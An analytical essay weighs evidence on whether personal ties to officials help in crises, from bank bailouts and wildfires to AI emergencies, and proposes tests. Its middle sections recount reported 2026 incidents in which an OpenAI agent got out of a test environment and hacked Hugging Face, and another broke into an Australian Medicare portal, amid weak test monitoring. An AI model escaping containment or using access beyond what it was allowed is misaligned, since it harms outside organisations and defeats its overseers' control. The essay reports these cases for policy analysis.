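According to Acemoglu and colleagues, a 2012 study by Raymond Fisman and his co-authors estimated that the value to firms of ties to Vice President Dick Cheney was close to zero. They looked at how connected firms' share prices responded to his heart attacks, surprise news about his career, the disputed 2000 election and developments in the Iraq war. Their estimates were precise, and they concluded that American institutions keep such ties from paying off.

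Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the crisis, an explanation they call "social connections meets the crisis". In November 2008 the Treasury had wide discretion over hundreds of billions of dollars, experts disagreed about what to do, and officials had to act fast with little oversight. In such conditions, an official will probably turn to people he already knows for advice and staff. Pablo Querubín and James Snyder's work on the American Civil War is broadly consistent with this, since politicians had substantial opportunities to enrich themselves during the war but not before or after.

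That explanation is plausible, but Geithner and Cheney differed in other ways. A Treasury secretary decides which banks get money, while a vice president decides much less on his own. A heart attack that the patient survives may also barely change investors' expectations. Acemoglu and colleagues added that Goldman Sachs, the only firm with an identifiable tie to Henry Paulson, gained nothing when he became Treasury secretary in 2006, during a boom. Its shares fell 2.0% that day while the market fell 1.6%. One firm's return on one day is weak evidence either way.

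The researchers' survey of earlier work suggests that ties to politicians usually matter less in the United States than in countries with weaker institutions. Using rumours about the health of Indonesia's President Suharto, Fisman estimated that connections to him accounted for about 23% of firms' value on average in the mid-1990s. When an American senator switched parties and changed control of the Senate, the effect was about 1%. An effect of 6% or more for ties to Geithner is unusually large by American standards.

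### Who gained from the connection

The Geithner result relies on share prices from 24 November 2008, which, unlike a memoir, can't reflect knowledge of how the crisis ended. But those prices show only what investors expected. Investors may share the popular belief that who you know decides everything in a panic, and may be just as wrong about it. Citigroup's shares fell when it got another rescue in February 2009, which suggests that investors had expected a more generous one.

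Even a correct forecast would be about the firms' gains, not the outcome of the crisis. A connected bank might gain because Geithner understood its problems better and designed a better rescue, which could benefit everybody. It might also gain because he took its calls and not a rival's, at the rival's or the taxpayer's expense. The same problem arises with the county manager who got his pumps from a friend while a place with worse flooding got none. The researchers thought corruption implausible and suspected that officials favoured familiar firms unintentionally.

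The later performance of connected banks that received public money would help to tell these explanations apart. These banks should do better than unconnected ones if ties give officials good information about which banks are sound, and the same or worse if ties bring favours. As Acemoglu and colleagues report, Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found in 2012 that politically connected firms were more likely to receive money from the bank rescue fund and performed worse than unconnected ones.

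That looks more like favours than good judgement. However, the connections were to Congress, not to Geithner, and nobody assigned them at random. Weak banks may have worked harder to make friends in Congress because they expected to need help, which would produce the same pattern even if the connections had no influence on who got the money. If the connections did influence who got the money, they made the response worse.

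### Deaths, departures and lots

An unexpected death breaks a tie at a time nobody chose. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Brian Roberts that found a US senator's unexpected death had a statistically significant but small effect on connected firms. But the death also ends the senator's seniority and committee seat, so a firm with no personal tie to the senator could lose from it too.

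Bank lending makes it easier to separate personal ties from institutional ones. A company's relationship with its bank consists partly of records, contracts and routines, and partly of one banker who knows the company's finance chief. When that banker dies, the institutional part survives. A researcher could compare how the company's loan terms change after the death with how they change for other companies at the same bank whose bankers stayed. If terms worsen only for companies that lost their banker, the personal tie probably helped in a way that the bank's records could not.

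Retirements are more common than deaths but are a weaker test, because a banker can put off retiring until a bad year has passed and can introduce the successor to old clients. A banker's move to another bank is more informative if the client follows, because the client then gives up the benefit of the old bank's records to stay with the banker. To test a claim about crises, a researcher would need departures shortly before a panic and would have to check whether the loans that friends extended were repaid, since cheap credit to a friend who then defaults helps the friend at the bank's expense.

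Lotteries can create ties. Newly elected members of the US House of Representatives draw lots for their turn to choose an office. Only the order is random, so members who already like each other and draw nearby numbers can choose neighbouring offices. A legislature that assigned seats or offices directly by lot would provide a better experiment.

Studying such chance meetings also takes a lot of data. In the lottery example, neighbours worked together well 54% of the time and other pairs 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, a researcher would need about 2,400 pairs of each kind, and more because each legislator belongs to many pairs. Few legislatures could provide that many pairs for a single crisis, so a researcher would probably have to count everyday behaviour, such as votes or jointly sponsored bills. If neighbours vote alike more often than other pairs, they have influenced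 each other, but they haven't necessarily voted for better laws.

Random assignment and deaths also test different kinds of ties. A randomly assigned neighbour is a recent acquaintance, while the death of a client's banker of twenty years ends a long relationship. Finding no effect from neighbours therefore wouldn't show that old friends don't matter, and a large effect from a banker's death wouldn't show that meeting a stranger for coffee a few times helps.

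The table lists the results for actual appointments, departures and connections.

| Design | Tie | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled ambassador turnover, Malis | Ambassador's contacts, together with the office and influence in Washington | New armed dispute with the United States | Up 2.2 points a year (standard error 1.1) |
| Same | Same | US exports to the country | Down about 10% |
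| Same schedule, Malis in 2023 | Appointed ambassador compared with an acting official | Access to the president, sensitive cables, presidential visits | Less of each under acting officials |
| Geithner's nomination, Acemoglu and colleagues | Bank executives who had met him | Share prices compared with similar firms | Up about 6% after the first full day and 12% after ten |
| News of Geithner's unpaid taxes, same researchers | Same | Share prices | Down 7.9 points in raw returns, imprecise after adjustment |
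| Cheney's heart attacks and other news, Fisman and co-authors | Firms with ties to Cheney | Share prices | About zero |
| Rumours about Suharto's health, Fisman | Firms with ties to Suharto | Share of firms' value | About 23% |
| A senator's unexpected death, Roberts | Firms connected to the senator | Effect on the firms | Significant but small |
| Comparison without random assignment, Duchin and Sosyura | Firms with ties to Congress | Bailout money and later performance | More likely to get money, worse performance |

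## How far the evidence supports building ties before transformative AI

There is no natural experiment on an AI crisis, so the advice to make friends in government before transformative AI arrives has to rest on evidence from bank panics, wildfires and embassies. That argument needs more premises than the saying "you can't surge trust" suggests.

### The argument and the people who make it

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

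1. A crisis involving AI is likely during crunch time.
2. Once it starts, nobody will have time to build trust.
3. Ties that people formed earlier change how it ends.
4. People can tell now whose trust will matter then.
5. An hour spent on ties does more good than an hour spent on other preparations.

gabsherm supplies much of this for advocates. The essay predicts a handful of moments over the next few years when the US government has the political will to act on AI risks. It recommends long-term relationships with the legislative staff who draft bills, because members of Congress tend to take cues from people close to them before they listen to outside experts. Other people who plan for a sudden AI crisis also want relationships with officials and their staff. But some of them complain that when they ask colleagues for a plan, the colleagues say they would fly to Washington and talk to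 everyone they know there. These planners want a written list of specific tasks that each organization updates twice a year, and they see relationships as something that makes the list work better.

An older version of the advice is that AI safety researchers need to be close enough to the leading AI companies, before crunch time, to get their methods into the systems those companies release. Some people also speculate that groups of two to four could get far more done if they already trusted each other and knew how each other thought. The airline crews who made fewer serious errors after several days of flying together are some evidence for that idea, but much weaker evidence for the value of befriending a Senate aide.

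*What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, an essay about AI risk, gives a reason to form friendships that doesn't depend on any past crisis. It says that people who don't know how to solve an emergency should mostly build general abilities, including accurate trust in one another's words and practice at accomplishing things in groups. That is a good argument for having a circle of colleagues who can tell when one of them is guessing, but a poor one for befriending a particular aide, which is narrow preparation, useful only if the aide holds the right post at the right time. The essay also lists calling in favours from friends, along with skipping sleep, as a way to borrow from the future.

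Only some crises move too fast for advocates to build ties after they begin. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue in days, but it passed the cyber-incident law on gabsherm's list in 2022, after a hack in 2020. An advocate who knew nobody when that hack became public had at least a year to meet the people drafting the law.

Chatham House, a London policy institute, also expects decision-makers in an AI crisis to have little time, but most of its remedies do not depend on personal ties. They include treaties drafted in advance, hotlines between governments, emergency channels between companies and officials, and scenario exercises. Its example of such a treaty is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which existed in draft years before governments were willing to adopt it. It also lists established interpersonal contacts among several things that existing networks of technical experts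 can offer in a crisis.

### What carries over from fires, cockpits and embassies

Wildfires return every summer, and American ambassadors in Lima repeatedly had to deal with the same tuna boats. A sheriff who has been through six fires with a district ranger knows how that ranger behaves in a fire. An advocate who has met an official for coffee for three years has only seen how the official behaves in ordinary meetings, since neither of them has been through an AI crisis.

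The lack of precedent could also make ties matter more. An AI emergency could easily leave officials with the wide discretion and lack of time that Acemoglu and colleagues thought made connections to Geithner valuable. The chain of command might also be unclear, as it was when earlier relationships seemed most useful in the Swedish and Canadian wildfires. But officials who turn to people they know won't necessarily get better advice.

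Fire crews also all want to put out the fire, while AI companies, regulators and advocates often disagree about what a good outcome would be. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Big AI is Blitzing Washington* describes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, holding closed-door meetings on Capitol Hill and in the White House days after his company's AI had attacked another firm. It reports that OpenAI spent a record $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million. Technology companies retained 234 lobbyists for AI policy in six months, about one for every 2.3 members of Congress.

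gabsherm sees the industry's lead as a reason for advocates to catch up. An official who hears only from companies might learn a lot from one informed friend outside them. But if each side's friends push in opposite directions, their efforts partly cancel out. An advocate who has spent years winning an official's confidence also has a reason not to criticize that official in public.

Private access also disadvantages everyone else. CBS News' *AI, tech leaders are lobbying Trump health officials* describes a chat room where US health officials had spent a year talking with technology companies. In February 2026, officials used it to invite companies to a Food and Drug Administration session on health chatbots. At least 35 industry organizations attended, but the session was not on the agency's public calendar. Legal experts said the chat room resembled a federal advisory panel, which would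 have to operate in public. People could raise the same objection to a chat room between officials and safety advocates.

Staff turnover weakens ties before a crisis arrives. If a quarter of Senate aides leave their posts each year, the chance that a particular aide is still there after three years is 0.75³, or 42%. If that post has a one-in-four chance of being decisive, an advocate who knows the aide has about a 10% chance of having a contact in the decisive post. Promotion could raise that figure, since a junior aide who leaves may end up somewhere more powerful. But a change of administration can remove many contacts at once.

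Whole institutions can also disappear. gabsherm notes that the government had restructured its AI Safety Institute and narrowed its mission, while other advisory bodies had gone dormant or been dissolved, one of them in the middle of an investigation. gabsherm presents these losses as gaps that advocates need to fill, but they also show that an official can quickly lose the post that made a friendship useful.

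The same thing happens in companies. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had fired safety team members who had worked on the investigation of that year's best-known AI incident. An outsider who had befriended one of them would still have the friend but no longer a contact inside the company. The friend might now speak more freely, which would help a journalist more than someone trying to stop an attack in progress.

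### Who contacted whom in 2026

That incident began when an *agent*, an AI program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, got out of a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai report in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and that OpenAI didn't notice it until after Hugging Face had contained it and called the FBI. They also report that the companies first communicated about it on or around 20 July. Their sources were Hugging Face's co-founder and people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

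Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* gives an earlier date for the first contact. OpenAI got in touch on 16 July, the day Hugging Face announced the attack, to ask about its effects. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. Both dates could be right if the co-founder didn't count the first message as communication about the hack.

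The intrusion was already over on either date. A friendship between the two security teams could not have shortened it, because nobody at OpenAI knew it was happening, though it might have helped OpenAI recognize its own agent a few days sooner. Later contacts could affect only what followed. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since learning of the breach. The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 24 July that he was flying to San Francisco, and that OpenAI confirmed the companies had met.

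Some people who had planned for an AI crisis later reported that their planning helped them respond to this one. Their testimony has the same weakness as a memoir, because people who have put work into a plan will probably judge it useful whether or not it helped. It is also stronger evidence for planning than for ties.

Two OpenAI employees had access to top executives, but it doesn't seem to have helped. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that the two emailed the executives months before the attack, worried that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. However, the reporters wrote about these emails after the attack. To judge how much the warning should have counted, we would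 need to know how many similar warnings the executives had received about tests that went well.

Hindsight also affects how we judge the technical warnings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs that OpenAI's agents had sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face as early as 13 May. He said that catching this "could've prevented" the July attack. He may be right, but knowing about the attack makes the files look like a warning, and Hugging Face presumably receives many odd files that lead to nothing.

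### The email to a public inbox

A second incident is much better documented. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. The table divides the 89 days between the breach and the portal's closure into four intervals.

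| Interval | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring at OpenAI |
| Internal record until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | At least 29 days | A rule on when to notify, or a friend willing to call early |
| Email until staff read it | 1.5 days | A closely watched inbox, or a named contact |
| First reading until the portal went offline | 4 days | Faster checks, or a quick call to OpenAI |

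A personal tie could have removed the day and a half when the email lay unread, about 2% of the total. OpenAI had sent the email to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, so checking that inbox more often would have done the same.

In the last interval, the agency's staff spent several days confirming that the vulnerability was real. A friend at OpenAI might have helped them do it faster, but the email had already offered a briefing and supporting evidence, which they could have accepted without a personal tie.

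A tie might have made the biggest difference during the 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had planned to give agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A security engineer at OpenAI with a friend at Services Australia might have phoned in August, but only by going against the company's plan. The same article cites a report that Richard Marles, Australia's acting prime minister, met Altman in early September, and that Marles said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach. One official meeting isn't a personal tie, and Altman may not have known about the breach.

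The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke to Altman on 24 September. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Albanese called how OpenAI notified his government unacceptable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, Albanese said Altman acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch". Both men seem to have blamed procedure, and neither is reported to have said that the two organizations needed to know each other better.

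It would also have been hard to choose the right contact in advance. An advocate listing the Australians to know in an AI emergency would probably have started with the country's AI Safety Institute. But Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer at Services Australia, handled much of the response. On 19 September, four days after the portal went offline, a minister's representative texted him to ask whether the agency had involved the institute. He replied that it hadn't.

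These incidents may make ties look less useful than they are. If an engineer notices something odd, phones a friend at another company and stops the problem that afternoon, the government won't publish records of it, so the case will probably be missing from the evidence.

### What one tie is worth

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI crisis and a 10% chance that a contact then holds a decisive post. Suppose too that the tie raises the chance of a good ending by 20 percentage points, which is roughly the impression that memoirs give. One tie then adds

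0.5 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.01,

or 1 point in 100, to the chance of a good outcome. With a tie effect of 2 points, it adds 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Whether that is a good use of time depends on what else the advocate could do with it. Suppose forming one tie and keeping it up for three years takes 60 hours. The next table compares it with three other ways to spend 60 hours, again with invented numbers. The third column gives the chance that the preparation proves relevant, for instance because the contact holds the decisive post or somebody uses the plan.

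| Use of 60 hours | Chance of a crisis | Chance it is relevant | Effect if relevant | Added chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tie, as memoirs suggest | 50% | 10% | 20 points | 10 in 1,000 |
| One tie, small effect | 50% | 10% | 2 points | 1 in 1,000 |
| A written plan or draft law | 50% | 15% | 5 points | 3.75 in 1,000 |
| A joint exercise | 50% | 30% | 3 points | 4.5 in 1,000 |
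| A formal emergency channel | 50% | 40% | 1 point | 2 in 1,000 |

Under these assumptions, the tie beats the written plan only if its effect is larger than 7.5 points, and beats the exercise only if it is larger than 9. No study described so far has measured the effect of a personal tie on how a crisis ended, so nobody knows whether the true effect exceeds either threshold. The ambassador study estimated an effect on whether disputes begin, and it didn't isolate the effect of ties.

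The evidence for the other rows is no stronger. A plan may not fit the crisis that comes, and people may ignore a channel. I rated plans and exercises as more likely to be relevant because they can survive a change of staff, though an exercise loses value as its participants leave.

The table treats ties and plans as alternatives, but a friend in the right office might be the reason anyone reads the plan. If such a friend raises the chance that somebody uses the plan from 15% to 65%, but holds the decisive post only 10% of the time, the tie adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 1.25 in 1,000. That is a little more than the small-effect tie adds by itself, but less than writing the plan adds.

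Each additional tie helps less than the one before. Ten contacts whose chances of holding the decisive post are independent give a 65% chance that at least one does. That chance would be lower if a single election could remove them all. If the effect is 20 points and a second well-placed friend adds nothing, the ten together add 6.5 points rather than ten.

### High stakes and weak evidence

Even the small figure might justify the effort. If the difference between a good and a bad ending is a million lives, a 1 in 1,000 chance of making that difference saves a thousand lives on average, for 60 hours' work. Many ties also take much less than 60 hours, because people form them while doing something else. They bring information and pleasure in ordinary times too, which can be reason enough to form them.

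*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) mainly argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make it harder to gather the evidence that good governance needs. A policy that relies only on existing evidence will also neglect some risks, because researchers don't choose the problems they study at random. Both points apply to some extent to personal ties, since disputes that friends settle quietly are missing from the record.

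High stakes are a stronger reason to prepare than to prepare by building ties. They multiply every row of the table equally, so if the small-effect tie saves a thousand lives, the written plan saves 3,750. They also multiply harm. If a tie made a good ending 2 points less likely, perhaps because the official trusted a friend who was wrong, the same 60 hours would lead to a thousand deaths.

Expected value also depends heavily on the least reliable evidence. Suppose someone assigns a 10% chance to the 20-point effect, a 60% chance to the 2-point effect and a 30% chance to no effect. The average is 3.2 points, or 1.6 in 1,000 for one tie, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the 10% chance that memoirs are right. If half of the 30% went instead to an effect of minus 5 points, the expected value of one tie would drop to about 1.2 in 1,000.

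Adopting a rule early that requires companies to report incidents can improve later decisions, because the reports provide evidence about incidents. But an advocate who makes friends in Washington will still not know ten years later whether the friendships helped, unless somebody keeps records.

### Tests that AI organizations could run

The cheapest test would be for staff at an AI company, a regulator or an advocacy group to log, every three months, the people outside their organization whom they would call in an emergency. They would record how they know each person and whether that person's successor would take the call. Giving people and posts separate identification numbers, as in the American wildfire project, would show when a contact had left a post.

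For a few likely incidents, staff would also estimate the chance of reaching somebody who could act within six hours, first with their present contacts and then if strangers held the same posts. Only the first forecast can be checked against events, but comparing the two records, before the outcome is known, how much difference each person expects the ties to make. Memoirs cannot do this because they are written afterward.

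AI incidents have become common enough to make such a log worth keeping. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published six reports under a new framework for disclosing cases where its models misbehaved. For each case, the log can record, for example, when the company found the problem, when it told the affected party and when that party acted. These times measure outcomes better than participants' own ratings of how well they worked together.

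On-call rotas could provide a natural experiment, because the security team decides weeks ahead which engineer will be on duty when an incident happens. Whether that engineer knows a counterpart at the affected organization would then be unrelated to how serious the incident is. Comparing the same engineer's response times when working with acquaintances and with strangers would also remove differences in skill between engineers. The researcher would have to check that engineers don't swap shifts or hand difficult calls to a colleague with better contacts. Dismissals would be a poor substitute for rotas, since OpenAI fired people who had worked on the incident itself.

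Reviewers who don't know the outcome could judge past responses. An organization would give them the messages up to the moment of a decision, with names replaced by job titles, and ask how good the decision was and how likely the response was to succeed. Somebody else would then record who knew whom, only after the reviewers had finished. The Australian documents would suit this method if the reviewers came from abroad and hadn't followed the story.

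Exercises offer the most control. Chatham House already runs scenario exercises, and an organizer could use them to test the effect of ties by asking participants in advance whom they know, then randomly pairing each with an acquaintance or with a stranger of similar seniority from the same kind of organization. A third group could pair strangers who had spent the previous afternoon working together, to test whether people can build trust quickly. Judges would score the results without knowing which pairs were which.

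If strangers succeed half the time, such an exercise would need about 90 pairs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 20 percentage points. Detecting 7.5 points, the threshold for beating the written plan, would take nearly 700 pairs in each group, and detecting 2 points nearly 10,000. Three groups of 90 pairs, each spending three hours on the exercise, would use 1,620 hours of participants' time, the same as 27 ties at 60 hours each. That would be a modest amount of time to spend learning whether effects as large as those in memoirs occur even under favourable conditions.

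The exercise would have to include conflicting interests. In most rehearsals everyone wants to solve the problem, whereas OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia what it had found. An organizer could give one player in each pair a private reason to stay quiet, such as a product launch that week, and measure how long that player takes to call a friend versus a stranger.
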